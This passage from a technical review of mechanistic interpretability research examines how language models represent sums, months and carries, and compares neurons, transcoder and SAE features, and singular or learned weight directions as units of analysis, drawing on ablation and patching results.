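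The model often computed the correct sum even when it got the month wrong. For "twenty months after October", the sum is 30 and the answer is June. On months questions that the model answered incorrectly, 63% of the swaps still produced the correct sum. Many of these errors must therefore arise later, when the model converts the sum into a month. Someone who looked only at the final answers could mistake these errors for failures of addition.

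Swaps in the other direction, from addition into the three cyclic tasks, gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time at layer 18. For weekdays, this required counting Monday as 5 instead of 1, and a separate steering experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues found these numberings by looking at the results, and they acknowledge that they don't understand how the model numbers the days. The ablations don't depend on any numbering, so they are the better evidence for weekdays.

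The gated MLP also suggests how a neuron can combine two inputs. Each neuron's activation is the product of two factors, which can depend on different inputs. In one neuron with period 5, the first factor is large when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second is large when the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons divide the inputs this way. In ordinary addition, both factors of every neuron respond to both numbers, which is consistent with the difficulty of swapping one number separately.

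Several neurons with the same period then act together. Each has a fixed output direction on the circle, and its activation determines how far it pushes in that direction. For 18 + 4, the combined pushes on the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 point towards 22. Changing one neuron therefore changes the direction of the combined push rather than removing one possible answer, and the size of the change depends on the other neurons in the group.

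The circles don't explain everything that later layers use. Feucht and colleagues had to set the positions at ten times their natural distance from the centre to change the answer by moving the sum along the circles. Even then, the method worked well for some questions about months and largely failed for others. Goodfire calls the explanation "compelling, but incomplete".

### The same test with 87 learned features

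Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the selection in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), using transcoder units instead of neurons. Transcoders are wider networks trained to imitate an MLP with only a few units active at a time. Each unit, called a feature, has its own output vector, so the write score applies unchanged.

With the same subspace and the same threshold of 0.4, they found 48, 50 and 87 features in three transcoders for layer 18. When they subtracted the contribution of the 87 features from the MLP's output, accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. It was 23.6% when they zeroed the 28 neurons, almost exactly the same as in the original ablation.

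The features did slightly less damage than the neurons, although there were three times as many of them, so there is no sign that the neurons were a poor choice of unit. Most of the features were near copies of the neurons. Of the 87 features, 63 had output vectors closely aligned with that of one of the 28 neurons (a cosine above 0.7), and their activations across sums had an average correlation of 0.78 with that neuron's. The other 24 were less closely aligned, and only 10 of them were active on addition problems.

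Shabalin and Piotrowski regard these 24 as by-products of incomplete training, because removing them alone had no noticeable effect. Their own numbers make this doubtful:

| Features removed | Accuracy on addition | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 0 |
| The 63 close copies | 75.2% | 19.1 |
| The other 24 | no noticeable change | about 0 |
| All 87 | 30.6% | 63.7 |

If the effects added up, removing all 87 features would cause a drop of about 19 points. The actual drop is 64 points, so the interaction is about 45 points by the formula in the last section. The 24 features seem to matter a great deal once the 63 are gone. The 24 may partly replace the 63, or removing either set alone may only narrow the right answer's lead, while removing both reverses it. In either case, testing the 24 alone was not enough to show that they don't matter.

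The experiment shows that the result holds when the units change, but it doesn't test the other choices. It uses the subspace and threshold from the original study, and all three transcoders approximate the same layer of the same model. Kantamneni and Tegmark found similar circular representations of numbers in three language models, so other models may well contain comparable groups of neurons, though Feucht and colleagues caution against assuming this. Feucht and colleagues also tested only addition, so their study doesn't show whether the 28 neurons take part in subtraction or in tasks without numbers.

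### Choosing directions by effect or by size

DAS and SVD both reduce a large space to a few directions, but they use different criteria to choose them. The leading SVD axis of the input weights is the direction that the neurons read most strongly in total, regardless of what it means. The DAS subspace holds the directions whose contents change the answer as a hypothesis predicts. DAS therefore needs a hypothesis and suitable prompts, and it searches only for the quantity that the researcher specifies. SVD needs neither, so it can reveal an axis that the researcher had not considered.

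*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares methods on the carried one itself. It tests whether copying the carry signal from one two-digit sum to another changes the answer as it should. For example, if the model receives the "no carry" signal from 30 + 47 while computing 17 + 25, its answer should change from 42 to 32. One method learned its directions with DAS. Another learned which principal components to swap, where the principal components are the directions in which the activations vary most. A third learned which single entries of the residual stream to swap. The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the predicted answer, averaged over layers, with the best layer's percentage in brackets.

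| Directions | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by DAS | 54 (65) | 31 (35) |
| Selected principal components | 37 (56) | 32 (44) |
| Selected single entries | 47 (58) | 33 (43) |

In Llama, DAS did best and the principal components did worst on average, which suggests that directions of large variation are a poor starting point for finding a carry. In Gemma, DAS had no advantage, and its best layer scored lower than the best layers of the other methods. So learning directions by their effect doesn't always find better ones. All the scores are well below the 96.6% that Feucht and colleagues reached for the whole sum in Llama. The prompts and scoring differ, but one would expect a low score for the carry if the model adds on circles and has no separate carry to copy.

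Size can still be a useful guide when researchers measure it on the task. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same model on months questions, which raised its accuracy from 36.3% to about 72% on a set that included much larger numbers of months. The fine-tuning also made the circles at layer 18 more regular. But copying the improved circles for the two inputs into the original model raised accuracy only to 37.3%, no better than copying a random subspace of the same dimension. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most recovered most of the gain. The method chose these directions by size, as one chooses leading axes, but it measured the difference between a model that could do the task and one that often couldn't.

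## Singular directions and other units in place of neurons

Feucht and colleagues used directions in the residual stream to find neurons. Other researchers treat directions in the weights as the units themselves, because neurons are often polysemantic. If a neuron helps with both carrying and something else, a list of carry neurons is a poor description of how the network carries, even if the list does well in ablations.

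### Singular vectors read as words

In 2022, researchers applied SVD to the weights of GPT-2 and tried to interpret the singular vectors without running the model on any text. They used the model's vocabulary, whereas Kruthoff needed labelled sums to interpret an axis. The last matrix in a language model turns the residual stream into a score for each token. A singular vector on the residual stream side of an MLP matrix has as many entries as the residual stream, so the last matrix can turn it into token scores too. If the tokens with the highest scores are "puppy", "kitten" and "vet", the direction presumably has to do with animals.

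The researchers labelled the first 40 directions of $W_{\text{in}}$ by hand in each of the 24 layers of GPT-2 medium. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80% of its top tokens shared a theme. Few directions in the first layers passed, but most did in the later ones. Random matrices gave no themes. They then had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of every MLP in three sizes of GPT-2. GPT-3 reported themes for about 40 to 50% of directions in early layers and 80 to 90% in late ones, although it tended to report themes where there were none.

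In the hand-labelled data, the first singular vector was usually not interpretable and mainly corresponded to the most common or rarest tokens. Kruthoff's interpretation of the leading axis as carrying may well be right for a network that only adds, but in a language model the direction that the neurons respond to most strongly is more likely to be something that all text has in common, such as word frequency.

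A themed list of words is weak evidence that the model uses a direction for anything. SVD also gives themed lists when applied to a table of how often words occur in different documents, with no neural network involved. The method could miss a carry signal too, because no obvious group of words goes with "add one to the next column".

### Deleting a direction

One can test whether a direction matters by subtracting its term from the matrix, which leaves $W - \sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top}$. The researchers did this in an attention head of GPT-2 medium that had one direction for fire and another for ice. Deleting the fire direction lowered the probability of "fire" after a fitting prompt much more than deleting other directions did, while deleting the ice direction raised that probability. But deleting a single direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, probably because many layers do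 similar work.

Deleting an input direction from an MLP can remove one of the signals a neuron reads without zeroing the whole neuron. Suppose the first entry of the residual stream holds the carry, the second holds something else, and a neuron has reading vector (1, 1). Zeroing the neuron removes its response to both signals. Deleting the direction (1, 0) from the input weights changes the reading vector to (0, 1), so the neuron still responds to the second signal. Deleting a direction therefore avoids the problem that Hakimi and colleagues raised about neurons with two roles.

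Deleting a direction doesn't avoid the problem of choosing a replacement value. If the carry entry is 1 when there is a carry and −1 when there is none, deleting the direction makes the neurons behave as if the entry were 0, which never happens in the intact network. Kruthoff used the leading axis only to plot the neurons. Deleting the axis and checking whether the errors are all missing carries would test its meaning more directly.

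A more basic objection is that SVD only returns directions at right angles to each other, and no more of them than the smaller side of the matrix, which is 768 for GPT-2 small. A network may use many more, since far more directions fit into the same space if they only have to be nearly at right angles, and the overlap does little harm if few are active at once. If a model used 10,000 such directions, SVD would miss most of them.

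The researchers agreed, but replied that SVD might still find a reasonable share, and that it might also return a useful average where the network places related directions close together. For example, if two neurons have reading vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the leading singular direction is (0.95, 0.32), halfway between them. The second is (−0.32, 0.95), which measures their difference, and neither direction matches either neuron's reading vector. An average may be good enough for "fire" and "heat", but not for "carry" and "large digits", which could easily lie close together because sums with carries tend to have large digits.

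### Masks learned from behaviour

*Beyond Components* keeps the singular directions but lets the model's behaviour decide which ones matter. Each direction gets a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1. For an MLP's input weights, the masked layer computes

$$\sum_k \sigma_k\,\big(v_k \cdot (m_k\,x + (1 - m_k)\,x')\big)\,u_k$$

where $x$ comes from the original prompt and $x'$ from a contrasting one. A direction with a mask value of 1 keeps its own signal, and one with 0 receives the signal from the other prompt, so this is activation patching one direction at a time. The weights stay fixed while training adjusts the masks to reduce two quantities: the difference between the masked and the full model's predictions (measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when they are identical) and the sum of the mask values.

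The study examined GPT-2 small on three tasks. In indirect object identification, the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In the greater-than task, it must predict a larger number than one in the prompt. In the third task, it chooses "he" or "she" to fit a name.

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked | Accuracy, full | Exact match |
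|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater than | 4.8% | 0.23 | not given | not given | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The pronoun result is strong, but the greater-than result is harder to judge. Exact match seems to mean that the masked model makes the same prediction as the full model, which happened in only a third of cases. That measure may be too strict when many numbers are correct, but without an accuracy figure, the result doesn't support the paper's conclusion that removing 95% of the directions had minimal impact.

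The percentages also make the sets look smaller than they are. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 singular directions, judging by the ranks of its matrices, so 8.7% is about 3,200. Roughly half of the 37,000 are in MLPs. If the percentage pools all directions, the masks could have kept anywhere from none to 17% of the MLP directions on the indirect object task. The results are therefore weak evidence about how few directions an MLP needs.

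Kruthoff's learned masks reproduced the model's behaviour much better than keeping the directions with the largest singular values, or random ones. The largest singular value can belong to a direction that isn't specific to the task. In one attention head, the leading direction responded 20 to 25 times more strongly to the first token of a prompt than to later ones, whatever the task, and other heads showed the same pattern. The directions that helped with the indirect object task included the 7th, which separated names from actions, and the 28th, which marked names, so an analyst who looked only at the leading directions would have missed both.

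The masks can only keep or drop the singular vectors as they are. If the network needs the direction (1, 0) in the two-neuron example above, the mask has to keep both singular directions, although one direction would be enough. DAS doesn't have this limitation because it can rotate its directions.

Singular directions of an MLP's input weights also don't act independently, even though they are orthogonal, because each neuron adds their signals before applying the nonlinearity $f$. Suppose a ReLU neuron's pre-activation is $s_1 + s_2 - 1$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are signals from two singular directions. When both signals equal 1, the activation is 1. Removing either or both lowers it to 0, so the two directions act like an AND gate.

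### Weight components that can be removed in any combination

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split weights into pieces in a way that takes the nonlinearity into account. Like SVD, their method writes each matrix as a sum of pairs of an input and an output direction:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

But training finds the pairs. They need not be at right angles, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. $\Delta$ is the part of the matrix that the pieces leave out, and training keeps it small.

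A separate network estimates how important each piece is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 0 may be weakened by any amount or removed, and a piece with importance 1 has to stay. Training favors marking few pieces as important, while requiring the model's predictions to stay the same under many different ablations of the others. It draws some of these ablations at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible.

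Requiring that *any combination* of the unimportant pieces can be removed is stricter than requiring only that all of them can be removed together. Suppose one piece raises an answer's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant if they were only removed together. Removing only one shifts the score by 5, so both are important under the stricter rule.

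When either of two pieces can add the carried 1, the rule doesn't determine which is responsible. The method can mark one piece as important and the other as unimportant, and every permitted ablation will leave the carry in place. Marking both would increase the training loss, so training favours marking only one, and the choice between them could be arbitrary.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Of the 38,912 available pieces, just under 10,000 were in use, and an average of 205 were important for each token. The table shows how well the model predicted ordinary text with the remainder $\Delta$ left out. The last column gives what share of its original training the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

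| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces kept | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 kept | 2.94 | 12% |

A loss of 2.94 is close to 2.71 in absolute terms, but the original model reached 2.94 after an eighth of its training. The 205 pieces evidently leave out much of what the model learned late in training.

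The "unimportant" pieces also can't be removed in every combination, only in most. When the search for damaging ablations ran for 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. It was 25.3 after 160 steps and 40.2 after 320, compared with 67.2 when all the weights were set to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable.

A better result is that the number of pieces in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 (by a different criterion from the one behind the 10,000) when Bushnaq and colleagues raised the number available eightfold. This suggests that the count reflects something about the model rather than the settings. Larger transcoders, by contrast, mostly use all the features researchers allow, often by splitting one feature into several narrower ones. With standard training, Bushnaq and colleagues' method also needed fewer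 active units than transcoders for the same loss, but this advantage disappeared when both had the same training objective.

Analyzing an MLP with these pieces still requires looking at neurons. A piece of $W_{\text{in}}$ reads one direction and spreads the result over many neurons, as a singular direction does. A separate piece of $W_{\text{out}}$ collects the activations of many neurons and writes one direction. The neurons still do the computation in between. Changing the unit also did not eliminate polysemanticity, since some pieces had two unrelated roles, depending on whether their input was strongly positive or strongly negative.

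### Small circuits made of neurons

The argument for other units assumes that neurons are a bad way to describe a model's computation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on Llama-3.1-8B by comparing neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network trained to reconstruct an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

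The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". Arora and colleagues ranked units, either neurons or SAE features, on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. They kept the top units, replaced the rest with their averages, and measured the gap between the scores of the two verb forms. They also did the reverse, removing only the top units. About 200 neurons were nearly enough to preserve the full gap, and removing them nearly eliminated it. SAE features did no better than neurons. The count of 200 treats a neuron at each token position as a separate unit, so the number of different neurons may be even smaller, out of 458,752 in the model.

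Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they used the entries of the MLP's *output* vector as "neurons". Arora and colleagues instead used the activations $a_i$, before $W_{\text{out}}$ mixes them, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because $f$ acts on each activation separately but not on the output entries.

The other change was a better estimate of each neuron's effect, called RelP. Ordinary gradients describe tiny changes, so they can be misleading when a function curves. RelP treats each nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier for the current input and splits the credit equally when two numbers are multiplied. For example, a gated neuron with $g \cdot x = 2$ and $r \cdot x = 3$ has activation $2 \times 0.881 \times 3 = 5.28$, where 0.881 is the multiplier from SiLU. RelP assigns 2.64 each to $g \cdot x$ and $r \cdot x$, which adds up to the activation.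 Multiplying each factor by its ordinary gradient gives 6.54 and 5.28, which add up to more than twice the activation.

RelP only ranks the neurons. The ablations that test the ranking use the original model, so errors in the approximation can't make a poor set look good.

Singular versus plural is a two-way distinction, like carry versus no carry, so the fact that its circuit can be so small is encouraging for a search for carry neurons. But 200 is still too many to interpret one by one, and the members of a small set don't necessarily have clear individual roles.

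A second experiment looked at those roles in a task where the model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with a large estimated effect and picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful. These formed six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other state capitals.

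The researchers chose both the neurons and the factors, so this is weaker evidence than a test with fixed rules. In a more systematic test on 50 similar questions, they varied a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 and could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of them. One neuron can evidently have a consistent role in a step of reasoning, though the result doesn't show that most of the 257 do.

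### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski, whose test of the 28 addition neurons was described in the last section, also studied how often transcoder features duplicate individual neurons. They searched 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models for features whose reading and writing directions both match those of a single neuron.

A gated neuron has two reading vectors, so they first had to find one direction to compare. When $g \cdot x$ is large and positive, SiLU changes it very little, and the activation is approximately

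$$(g \cdot x)(r \cdot x) = \tfrac14\big[((r+g)\cdot x)^2 - ((r-g)\cdot x)^2\big]$$

Large positive activations therefore come from inputs along $r + g$, and large negative ones from inputs along $r - g$. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign. This split also suits arithmetic, where one of the parity neurons that Feucht and colleagues found was always negative.

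Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, only 6% of the transcoder's features matched a neuron, but those features accounted for 58% of all feature activations. In the 27B model, the figures were 37% and 83%. Matches were much rarer in early layers, where neurons may be more polysemantic. A language model's carry neurons could be at either depth, so the result doesn't guarantee they will be easy to isolate.

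Matching features also behaved more like the original layer than the other features did. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the MLP and its transcoder respond to small changes in the input, using a score where 1 means perfect agreement in direction. For the layer they studied most closely in Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The matching features alone also scored about 0.3, while the others scored only about 0.05.

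They then trained the same transcoder twice from different random weights. With about 32,000 features, 9,800 appeared in both runs, and 7,600 of these matched neurons. They conclude that neurons may be the only structure in the MLP that transcoders find consistently. Their results with another type of transcoder, JumpReLU, don't fit this conclusion well. About 67,000 JumpReLU features appeared in both runs, but only 13,000 features matched neurons at all. The paper doesn't explain what the other 50,000 or more recurring features are.

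An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons, so it is unsurprising that a model trained to imitate the MLP recovers its neurons. The matches are good evidence that neurons describe what the layer computes, but weaker evidence that each neuron corresponds to one concept or step.

Transcoders sometimes found units that were easier to interpret than neurons. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself in 76% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each also responded to other things, and some transcoder features combined a few neurons into a unit more specific to the colour. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, but harder to interpret over their full range. Ablation affects the full range, so removing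 a neuron that is easy to label from its highest activations can cause unrelated errors.

### The carry variable in the benchmark

A fair comparison would test all these units on the same known step. The carry test in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark comes closest to this, and its results are in the last section.

Mueller and colleagues conclude from all their tasks that SAE features are no better than "neurons", a result that resembles Arora and colleagues' but concerns different units. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark, explains that "neuron" there means any single entry of a hidden vector, whether or not a nonlinearity acts on it. The carry test uses entries of the residual stream, so it doesn't measure how well MLP neurons represent a carry. It also doesn't include singular directions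 of the weights or the pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues learned.

The benchmark also shows that finding the parts of a model that matter for a task is easier than finding the carry. A separate section scores circuits of attention heads and whole MLPs by how far their behaviour is from the full model's, averaged over circuits of different sizes, where 0 is best. For arithmetic in Llama, random circuits scored 0.75 and the best methods scored 0.00 to two decimal places, but no method located the carry nearly as well.

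In the competition, one team improved the scores for locating variables by using nonlinear maps instead of fixed directions. For carrying, this kind of improvement would need an extra check, because a flexible enough map could compute the carry itself. If the residual stream holds the units digits 7 and 8, for example, the map could compute that their sum is more than ten, and so score highly even if the model had no separate carry signal.

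Kruthoff's main network would allow a more direct comparison. Its final MLP has 128 neurons and at most 128 singular directions. One could rank the neurons and the directions by their effect on carrying, remove the same number of each at every step, and see which set stops the carry after fewer removals and leaves the other digits intact.
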